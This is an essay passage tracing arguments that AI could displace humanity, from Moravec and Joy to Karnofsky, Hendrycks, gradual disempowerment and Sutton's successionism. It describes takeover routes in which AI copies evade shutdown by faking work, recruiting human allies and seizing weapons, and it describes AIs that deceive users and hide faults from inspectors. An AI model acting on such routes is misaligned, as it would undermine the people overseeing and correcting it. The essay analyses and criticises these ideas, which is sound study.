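Minsky thought that "mind-children" could think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem to them like a year, and the eight hours their makers slept would seem like about 900 years. Parents normally have years to correct a child, but the makers of these machines would have to get the upbringing nearly right before switching them on. Minsky asked who should decide what such minds would be like and how many there should be, but he didn't suggest an answer.

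### Who would agree to it

Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who did not want this future. "They'll get used to it," Moravec said, and added that they would be astonishingly rich. He then argued that nobody would be forced into anything. He expected people to choose to buy a robot that cleaned the house, and later to replace it with one that learned, then one that talked, then one that gave good advice.

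Someone who buys a cleaning robot has agreed only to have a clean house. If nine households in ten buy robots, anyone in the tenth who works as a cleaner loses that work too, and if the machines later outgrow human control, that household is affected as much as its neighbours. People have objected to pollution for the same reason, since drivers choose to buy cars without choosing the smog. A vote would show better than purchases whether people accept such a future.

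Moravec did not really believe that people had a choice. In the same interview he said that progress "is inflicted on people", just as evolution is, and compared those who try to influence it, himself included, to mosquitoes pushing a boulder. If that is true, asking for people's consent is pointless, and the free market doesn't provide their consent either.

Minsky tried his ideas on several audiences, and at least three-quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. His scientist friends disagreed, because they had centuries of problems they wanted to solve. These polls were only informal evidence of what people wanted, and someone who turned down an extra 400 years at a lecture might accept them if a doctor offered. Still, Minsky found the majority worrying and asked whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous, but he did not consider that they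 might have a right to refuse on behalf of their own species.

### The mammals of South America

Moravec also argued that replacement was normal in nature. In a passage from *Robot* that Joy quotes, he wrote that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, which he said was once populated by marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. He wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two Americas, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market.

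Northern mammals did fare better in the exchange. About half the genera of land mammals in South America today descend from northern immigrants, while only about a fifth of those in North America came from the south. But nearly every other part of the story is wrong or doubtful.

Many of South America's animals were placental mammals, not marsupials, including its native grazers, sloths and armadillos. The exchange also took millions of years. Most geologists think the isthmus was complete about three million years ago, but a few animals had crossed the water long before then. The rhinoceros-like *Toxodon* and the camel-like *Macrauchenia* lived alongside the newcomers for over two million years. They died out only around the end of the last ice age, when the climate was changing and human hunters had arrived. More than a hundred species of opossum still live in the Americas, and one has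 spread as far north as Canada.

The pouched "tigers" are Moravec's weakest example. Fossils now suggest that *Thylacosmilus*, a relative of the marsupials with enormous sabre teeth, disappeared at least a million and a half years before sabre-toothed cats reached South America, so the cats can't have driven it out, although competition with them once seemed the obvious cause.

In 2020 the palaeontologist Juan Carrillo and his colleagues analysed about 20,000 fossil finds to explain why the exchange was so uneven. They found that it was because more of the native southern mammals went extinct. Northern mammals had not moved south at a higher rate than southern mammals moved north, or produced new genera faster after they arrived. The fossils do not show how much of the extinction was due to competition. Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning had argued in 2016 that predators from the north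 were an important cause, because southern mammals had evolved without such efficient hunters.

### How newcomers cause extinctions

People have since repeated the experiment thousands of times by carrying species around the world. In 2019 the ecologist Tim Blackburn and two colleagues examined 953 extinctions since 1500 and found that introduced species had contributed to about 300 of them. Introduced species were the only recorded cause in fewer than half of those.

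Most of the best-known victims of introduced species were eaten or infected. Rats and cats killed birds on islands where nothing had hunted them before, and mosquitoes brought malaria to the birds of Hawaii. Competition harms many native species but seems to drive few of them extinct by itself. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species, and roughly as many introduced ones now grow wild there, but only about three of the natives have died out. Some ecologists warn that this view may be too hopeful, since plants can take centuries to disappear after their numbers start to fall.

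Some extinctions that look like a superior species outcompeting an inferior one have other causes. Black rats reached Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in about 1899, and within a decade the island's two native rat species had disappeared. Disease probably killed the native rats. A century later, researchers tested museum specimens and found a blood parasite in native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in those collected earlier.

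Britain's squirrels are a better case for Moravec. Grey squirrels, which people brought from North America in the nineteenth century, have replaced native red squirrels in most of England and Wales. Greys eat much of the same food and can displace reds through competition alone, but this happens around 20 times faster where greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that kills reds. In parts of Ireland and Scotland the trend has reversed because pine martens, which hunt squirrels, have returned and catch more greys than reds. So competition can remove a species from a large area, but another species can change the result.

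The closest precedent for Moravec's forecast may be the disappearance of the Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much this was due to competition, a changing climate or the Neanderthals' small numbers. The two groups also interbred, and most people outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. The interbreeding fits Moravec's idea of a family better than his account of the marsupials, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants humans to survive as a separate population, because the Neanderthals did not.

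Kevin Kelly, one of *Wired*'s founding editors, drew the opposite lesson from nature. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that most new species find a new niche because that is easier than displacing another species from an old one, and that climate change, comets and other troubles cause more extinctions than competing species do. He expected machines to have minds as unlike ours as a calculator's, and to leave people free to do whatever they wanted.

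Kelly gave no evidence, but research on introduced species mostly supports him about nature. He is less convincing about business. Companies often design machines for niches that people already occupy, because employers already pay wages for that work. Moravec's universal robot is meant to do any job a person can do, so its niche would overlap with people's about as much as possible.

Habitat loss supports Moravec better than his own example does. It is the most common threat to land species today, and farming is its main cause. When a farmer clears a forest to grow soybeans, the monkeys there die because the farmer has a more profitable use for the land, not because anyone is hunting them. This closely resembles how Moravec expected robot industries to raise the price of land and energy beyond what humans could afford, although humans, unlike monkeys, can own land and vote to protect it.

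### Joy's case for giving up some technologies

In April 2000 Joy brought Moravec's forecast to a large audience, for the opposite purpose. Joy, who had helped write the Unix operating system and the Java programming language, described how a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had convinced him that intelligent robots might arrive in his lifetime. He accepted Moravec's prediction that people might not survive them, but rejected the consolation that they would be humanity's descendants, writing that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

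Joy's argument has five steps:

1. Robots, engineered organisms and machines on the scale of molecules could all copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit.
2. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but these technologies may need only knowledge, so small groups could use them.
3. Defences would be about as dangerous as the threats. An artificial immune system for the planet, which Drexler had proposed, might attack the living things it was supposed to protect.
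4. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left.
5. The only realistic choice is "relinquishment", which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research that leads to them.

Joy had a precedent in the United States, which gave up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy thought inspectors could check similar promises about the new technologies, though on a larger scale than ever before. He also wanted scientists to take an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

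The precedent is weaker than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Armies also had fairly little use for germs that might infect their own soldiers, while almost every business could use a robot.

Joy treated two different dangers as one. A deadly virus might come from a small laboratory, which inspectors would struggle to find. A population of robots big enough to displace humanity would need mines, power stations and chip factories, because no small machine can yet make all its own parts. His second step therefore fits engineered diseases much better than it fits Moravec's robots. A ban on the robots might be easier to check, even if it would cost more.

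Joy also took an argument from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who had killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Joy called the murders criminally insane, but he saw some merit in a passage that Kurzweil had quoted. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, though they never choose to hand over power and the machines never seize it. Eventually nobody understands the system well enough to run it, and turning it off "would amount to suicide".

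This would be a takeover without conquest, and it would not require machines to multiply quickly or outbid people for land. Dependence alone would not bring it about. Cities would soon be in serious trouble without electricity, but the electrical grid doesn't govern them. People would lose control only if machines made the important decisions and nobody could replace them with machines that decided differently.

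Several replies focused on whether relinquishment was possible. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called Joy's proposal unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied these dangers for years. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil argued that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight rather than relinquishment.

Raj Reddy, the founder of the institute where Moravec worked, rejected the forecasts by Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he predicted that none of them would come true, because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions on AI, and several of them openly aim to build systems that exceed human abilities.

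### The Stanford panel

Joy and Moravec met on stage at Stanford on 1 April 2000, soon after Joy's essay appeared. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had invited them to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil and Moravec had each published a book in which machines overtook people within decades, and Hofstadter wanted to know whether this was "reasonable fact or complete fiction", in the words of a notice quoted in Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. Between 700 and 800 people came, according to an audience member's account, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000).

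Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel by leaving out anyone who, like Searle or Penrose, thought a mind might need a biological brain. The speakers argued instead about how soon intelligent machines would arrive and whether anyone should stop them.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Machines will match people within decades, and the benefits will be enormous |
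| Hans Moravec | Robots will match people in 30 or 40 years, and nobody can stop them |
| Bill Joy | People should give up the most dangerous technologies |
| Ralph Merkle, nanotechnology researcher | Research should go ahead quickly, with safer designs |
| John Holland, computer scientist | Progress will be slow without a better theory of intelligence |
| John Koza, computer scientist | Intelligence will need far more computing than the optimists think |
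| Kevin Kelly | Machines will fill many niches but will not replace people |

The astronomer Frank Drake also spoke, mainly about the search for intelligent life on other planets.

Holland compared AI to fusion power, where five decades of work and billions of dollars had not produced a working power station because scientists did not understand the problem well enough. The warning was reasonable, but AI has since advanced much faster than the theory of why it works.

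Koza had invented a way of evolving computer programs by selection. He reported that evolving a program for a very small piece of human perception, roughly a second's worth of brain activity, took about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, or months on an ordinary computer. Kurzweil replied that the amount of computation hardly mattered, because once one machine has learned something, any number of others can copy it. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at Koza's rate a machine would need about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to acquire an adult's abilities. AI companies now use more than that to train a single model, and then run many copies of it.

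Joy and Merkle sat next to each other and clashed several times. Merkle thought engineers could make self-copying machines safe by leaving out their instructions and broadcasting them from outside. A machine that escaped would then lack what the NASA team called closure of information, and could not reproduce. The design protects well against accidents, but it does little against someone who deliberately builds a machine with its own instructions, since storing them takes few resources. When Joy asked whether nanotechnology was mainly useful for attack or defence, Merkle avoided the question.

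Moravec answered Joy with an argument from biology that he had not used in his books about robots. He said the first living things evolved immune systems only after others began to feed on them. Society, he argued, would likewise develop defences against engineered diseases, because for every person who made one, a thousand would work on stopping it. During the covid pandemic, scientists produced effective vaccines in less than a year, which supports his reply, but more than a million and a half people had already died, even though nobody had designed that virus to resist a vaccine.

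Moravec also thought there was essentially no chance of stopping these technologies, because even a slight improvement lets one company grow at its competitors' expense. He had made the same argument about countries in the 1970s, and Joy's proposed treaties were a possible answer to it.

The audience mostly sided with Merkle and the optimists. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read a spoof press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on computers, and the room laughed. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing every kind of research without restraint would probably be naive.

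## From robots to copied software, 2001 to 2026

Moravec expected machines to multiply in factories. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that uploads could multiply by copying, but nobody has yet uploaded a human mind. Engineers instead trained programs on human writing, and these are as easy to copy as uploads would be. Most people who now argue that machines could outnumber humanity therefore have software in mind. Their arguments often resemble Moravec's, though few cite him and fewer cite de Garis.

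### Copying a model and finding somewhere to run it

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. A connection that carries ten billion bits a second can copy a trillion-byte file in about 13 minutes. NASA's lunar factory needed a working year to copy itself, and a human worker takes about 20 years to raise and educate.

In von Neumann's terms, though, software has the instructions and the copier but no constructor. Every working copy needs a computer, and people still build the computers, in chip plants that cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to finish. The population therefore has a ceiling:

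copies running at once = total computing speed ÷ computing speed each copy needs.

While there are idle computers, the number of copies can double in minutes. After that, it can grow only as fast as people install chips and reduce the computing each copy needs. If the supply of computing doubled every year and the amount each copy needed halved, the number of copies could quadruple annually. The copies might do the research to make themselves more efficient, but chip production would still limit the supply of computing.

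Electricity and money also limit how many copies could run. Nvidia's H100, a chip that data centres began using widely in 2023, does about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second and draws around 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. If a human-level copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, one chip can run ten. Three hundred million copies would need 30 million chips, which would cost roughly 900 billion dollars and draw 42 gigawatts, nearly a tenth of average American electricity use. Since chips seldom run at full speed, the true figures could be several times higher. The largest technology companies together spend about 900 billion dollars on data centres every year or two, so they could build enough capacity for such a population, but they could not do it secretly.

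Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects a smaller population of faster workers. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the computers used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies working day and night at ten times human speed would do as many hours of thinking as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. He adds that the physical world may slow them down. If a chemist spends half of a project waiting for reactions to finish, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the project's length.

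### Enough copies to win a war

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, used the number of copies to argue that AI could conquer humanity. He was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He asked readers to suppose that AIs, for whatever reason, worked together to overthrow humanity, and argued that they could win even if none of them was cleverer than a capable person:

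1. Training a human-level AI takes far more computing than running it.
2. Whoever trains the first one therefore already has enough computers to run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies earn money to rent more computers, and do research that makes each copy cheaper to run.
4. They come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.
5. They find places where people cannot switch them off, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by faking the work they are supposed to be doing on a company's servers.
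6. From there they build, infiltrate or take over enough weapons to win.

Karnofsky estimated the number of copies by adapting figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training the AI would take 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces.

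Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain was also 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The agreement is not entirely a coincidence, because Cotra's report drew on a 2020 study of the brain by Joseph Carlsmith, which discusses Moravec's calculation from the retina. This documented influence concerns only the estimate, and Karnofsky's essay names neither Moravec nor de Garis.

The figure of 300 million depends on an AI that takes far more computing to train than any so far. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. The same amount of computing could run roughly 160,000 copies for a year at the speed Karnofsky assumed, a workforce about the size of Google's. Karnofsky imagined an AI built around 2036. If human-level AI arrives sooner, with less training, its first population will probably be smaller and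 people will have more time to react before it grows.

Karnofsky kept Moravec's claim that human-level machines are enough to displace humanity, and the idea that they multiply by reinvesting what they earn. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, report that he called this a "population explosion". But he dropped Moravec's peaceful account of how people lose their place, in which machines do the same work for less. Karnofsky instead treats the number of copies as a measure of military strength.

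A recent school of critics thinks people can decide how much power AIs get. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished what an AI is able to do from the power people give it. Even three hundred million copies could do little as an army if people only let them answer customers' emails. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, defended the same framework, but only as long as there is no sudden break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

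Karnofsky had answered that businesses would connect AIs to robots, money and weapons because it would be profitable. He added that if they held back, most of the world's computers would be available to the first AI that escaped. His prediction about businesses has held up well, since companies now let AI agents write and run code, send messages and make purchases. Hiding a large population of AIs looks harder, because a million copies would need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. But a data centre that size would no longer stand out among the many that companies are building.

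He also considered whether AIs belonging to different companies and governments would hold each other in check, and argued that this fails if the AIs prefer each other's side to ours. The outcome then depends on whether they would. Copies of one model share the same dispositions, which might make it easy for them to conspire. But inspectors who find a fault in one copy have also found it in all the others, unless the model can distinguish an inspection from ordinary work.

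### Selection for selfishness

Karnofsky left it to later essays to explain why AIs would want to overthrow anyone. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave a reason that requires no malicious programmer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

1. Individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users will run many AIs with different goals and limits.
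2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models, train new ones on similar data and imitate successful rivals.
3. Some variants spread faster than others. People copy the AIs that seem to serve them best.

Hendrycks argued that selection will then favour selfish AIs. He used "selfish" in the biological sense, for behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, with or without selfish intention. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its own never to get caught. The rival's AI would have more options and usually earn more, so other firms would copy it. An AI that deceives its users, acquires resources or is hard to switch off may spread for the same reason. Competition also pushes firms to supervise their AIs less and delegate more to them.

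The selfish AIs Hendrycks describes would be harder to stop than the runaway factories that worried the NASA team, because customers change the AIs on purpose and exact copying preserves the changes.

In an invented example, a tenth of AI agents bend the rules, and people copy these 1.2 times as often as the honest ones in each generation. Without inspection, the rule-benders make up about half the population after 12 generations. If inspectors find and correct one rule-bender in ten each generation, the share settles at 40 percent. If they correct one in five, the rule-benders eventually die out. The three conditions therefore guarantee that selection acts on AIs, but not that its effect is stronger than people's efforts to counter it.

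The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich pressed this objection in *The selfish machine?* (2025). They compared AI development to domestication, in which intelligent breeders choose the traits they want, which may include obedience. They argued that such selection need not produce selfish machines, even in a ruthless market. They agreed with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be very dangerous.

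But a breeder can only select for traits he can see. In the example, the rule-benders that inspectors fail to recognise survive best, so inspection favours those that hide their faults. Hendrycks suggested that an AI might come to believe its own excuses, in which case making it honest would not help. Unlike a dog, an AI can also read about the tests it will face.

Events in the market partly support both sides. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model many users had grown fond of, but restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. Their attachment kept the model in ChatGPT for another six months, much as Hendrycks predicted, although OpenAI still retired it in February 2026. The record of self-driving cars supports the other side. Cruise lost its California permit to carry passengers without a driver after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner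 later stopped funding the service, while the more cautious Waymo expanded. Competition rewarded safety in this case because the harm was visible and a regulator could act on it.

Like Moravec, Hendrycks believes that competition decides which machines survive and that machine generations pass much faster than human ones. He leaves out Moravec's robots and asteroids. Most importantly, he doesn't share Moravec's consolation, because he doesn't think AIs would be our heirs in any sense worth celebrating. He warns that AIs might behave as "an invasive species". His reference list includes neither Moravec nor de Garis.

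One of Hendrycks's remedies nevertheless closely resembles Moravec's companies that police each other. He proposed a "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people strong enough to restrain any single AI that sought power. He recognised that the AIs might join forces against the people, a weakness Moravec had overlooked.

### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without selfish machines as well. In their account, every AI can do what its owner asks, and people still lose control of the economy, the culture and the state:

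1. These systems serve people partly because people vote, shop, strike and protest. They also do so because nothing works without human labour and thought.
2. AI replaces that labour wherever it is cheaper or better, and firms and countries that refuse to use it fall behind.
3. Wages shrink, so companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments live on taxes from AI profits and police the streets with machines, so they have less reason to listen.
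4. AIs also produce and pass on more of the culture, which no longer has to benefit people in order to spread.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation, for example, spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising.
6. People finally have too little influence to change course.

American companies currently depend on people both to make their products and to buy them. Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending.

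Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In one, people stay comfortable but most economic activity has nothing to do with them. In the other, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities. Moravec described almost exactly this second outcome in 1998. The paper cites Hanson, Hendrycks and a 2018 article by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, but neither Moravec nor de Garis, so Moravec's influence may have been indirect, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

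Its treatment of culture is also close to *Mind Children*. Moravec was pleased that culture might soon manage without human bodies, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would remove a safeguard. Until now, an ideology that ruined its believers has tended to perish with them. If machines can carry it, it may ruin people and keep spreading. Their example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that later models could imitate it when given a few lines of prompting. Sydney is a mild case, and it spread because people found it entertaining, so it is better evidence that machines can help preserve a pattern than that culture no longer needs a human audience.

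The argument seriously weakens Moravec's plan to support everybody by taxing robot companies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the plan only moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the government for everything just when it had stopped depending on them for taxes, soldiers or clerks. Like Binder, they compare such governments to those funded by oil. Norway is a counterexample here too, but it shows only that good institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence, and nobody has yet seen them survive the loss of every kind at once.

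People who own shares, which might seem safer than pensions, could still lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who argued that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. By one estimate, though, the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 percent of England. Most people would accept gradual disempowerment if it were like that, but the aristocrats lived among other human beings, who had no use for their food or air.

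Critics have also questioned whether such a slow process could finish without anyone stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that two of these gradual accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a strong assumption, because a decline that took 30 years would span 15 US congressional elections, and each would be a chance to change the rules. People could also ask their obedient AIs whether they were losing control and what to do about it.

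Kulveit and colleagues would answer that knowing is not enough. Every company gains by replacing its own workers, whatever happens to workers in general, and a country that holds back loses ground to those that don't. Fishermen have often emptied a sea even though they could all see it happening. But American regulators have rebuilt about 50 overfished stocks since 2000. They could do this because one government controlled the waters and could count the fish. The high seas, where no single government is in charge, have a worse record and are a closer match for competition between countries over AI. The paper recommends measuring people's influence, which would at least provide the equivalent of a fish count.

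The mathematician Andrew Critch, whom the paper quotes, estimated a 50 percent chance that people would gradually hand the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He thought the handover would most likely come between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. His forecast requires automated industries that can keep each other running without people, which the NASA team called closure. Without closure, the machines would still need human suppliers, who could bargain.

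### People who welcome succession

Some people regard succession as good news. Richard Sutton, the Turing Award winner, set out his reasoning for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
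4. Over time, "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power".

He concluded from this that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced people, is inevitable. Moravec influenced him directly. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Sutton quoted the passage from *Robot* in which Moravec advises humanity to "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

The last step of Sutton's argument is the weakest. The cleverest people do not run most countries, and Sutton himself told Patel that most of humanity has no say over who controls nuclear weapons. Intelligence helps in getting power, but so do armies, votes, money and arriving first. The first step also gives his conclusion less support than he needs, because people have banned chemical weapons and ozone-destroying gases without agreeing on how to run the world.

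Sutton thinks people should be glad. He told Patel that the universe had passed from dust to stars, then to planets, then to life, and was now moving on to designed beings. In *The future of AI*, a lecture summary, he wrote that AI should be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He describes AIs as children, and asks what parent would want a button to switch off a child that misbehaved. When an interviewer asked whether he would be at peace if AIs wiped humanity out, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

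Sutton is more consistent than Moravec about the machines' rights. Moravec was content to keep superior minds in bondage to fund people's pensions. At a 2023 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton called it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. Without that forced labor, people would lose their pensions and depend on the machines' goodwill. Sutton doesn't seem worried about this. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he told a conference that year that fear of AI is "exaggerated and stoked" by organizations and people who benefit from it, though companies selling AI also benefit when people are not afraid of it.

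Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but was not comforted by it. He said that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them merely because they were kin. He suggested that people should at least give AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to give, but agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". It is hard to see how the change could be both inevitable and voluntary, and Moravec had run into the same difficulty.

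Others would welcome succession only on certain conditions. Dan Faggella, who analyses the AI market, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so far above humanity that humans would want it to take over. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium he organized at the New York Academy of Sciences. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella answered that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree. In 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as the physicist Max Tegmark recalled in a book cited in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*.

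Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future". In *Can Humanity Survive AI* he proposed making it a crime to build AIs that could overpower people and had interests of their own. Hendrycks answered Page and Sutton by considering the future on the same cosmic scale they did. He argued that a future civilization might reach billions of galaxies and would lose at most a few for each year of delay. Even a century's delay would lose only a few hundred, so it would be well worth waiting to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of ruining everything.

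A simpler objection is that people don't have to prove they deserve to exist before they may defend themselves. *Alignment and succession* argues that they are entitled to protect their own lineage simply because it is theirs. One reader replied that some people may come to know an AI well and prefer it to children as a descendant. That may happen, but it would only justify letting those people choose for themselves, not for their neighbours.

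In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that the idea spreads because people who both build AI and fear it are under painful strain, and it is a relief to hear that replacing humanity is noble or inevitable. A reader objected that the thrill of possessing a terrible secret could explain belief in the dangers of AI just as easily. Kulveit answered that hardly any philosophers endorse succession, and that its arguments contain plain mistakes. The mistakes matter more than the psychology, since a comforting belief can still be true.

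### How much human work AI has replaced

All these forecasts assume that AI labour will replace human labour, and AI companies should be among the first places where this happens. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but that alone is weak evidence that it has replaced engineers. If engineers kept writing as much code as before and AI added nine times that amount, AI's share would be 90 percent without any engineer losing work.

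Research is a better test, because it is harder to hand over to AI and because automating it could speed up everything else. AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but this does not show how many researchers a company could do without. Counting the tasks AI finishes would not show this either, because researchers may give it only the tasks they expect it to manage. If it finishes half of those, it has done less than half of the research.

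If a researcher used 2,000 dollars' worth of AI a day, it would cost the company 500,000 dollars over a year of 250 working days. The company might get more than that in value, but it would be paying for both the researcher and the AI. Moravec's argument, by contrast, depends on machines costing less than the people they replace.

In the wider economy, young workers may be the first affected. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in 2025 and found that, since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in the same period might explain part of this, though the economists tried to account for conditions at each firm. The same year, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no unusual disruption in the American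 labour market as a whole.

Both studies stop in 2025, so they can't rule out a sharp fall later. In Hanson's model, wages rise for years before they collapse, so steady employment is consistent with both his forecast and a more hopeful one. The forecasts would begin to diverge once AI could do nearly all of an occupation's work and employers had enough computers to run it. If Hanson is right, pay in that occupation would then fall towards the cost of running a copy, even if customers were buying more of the work than ever.
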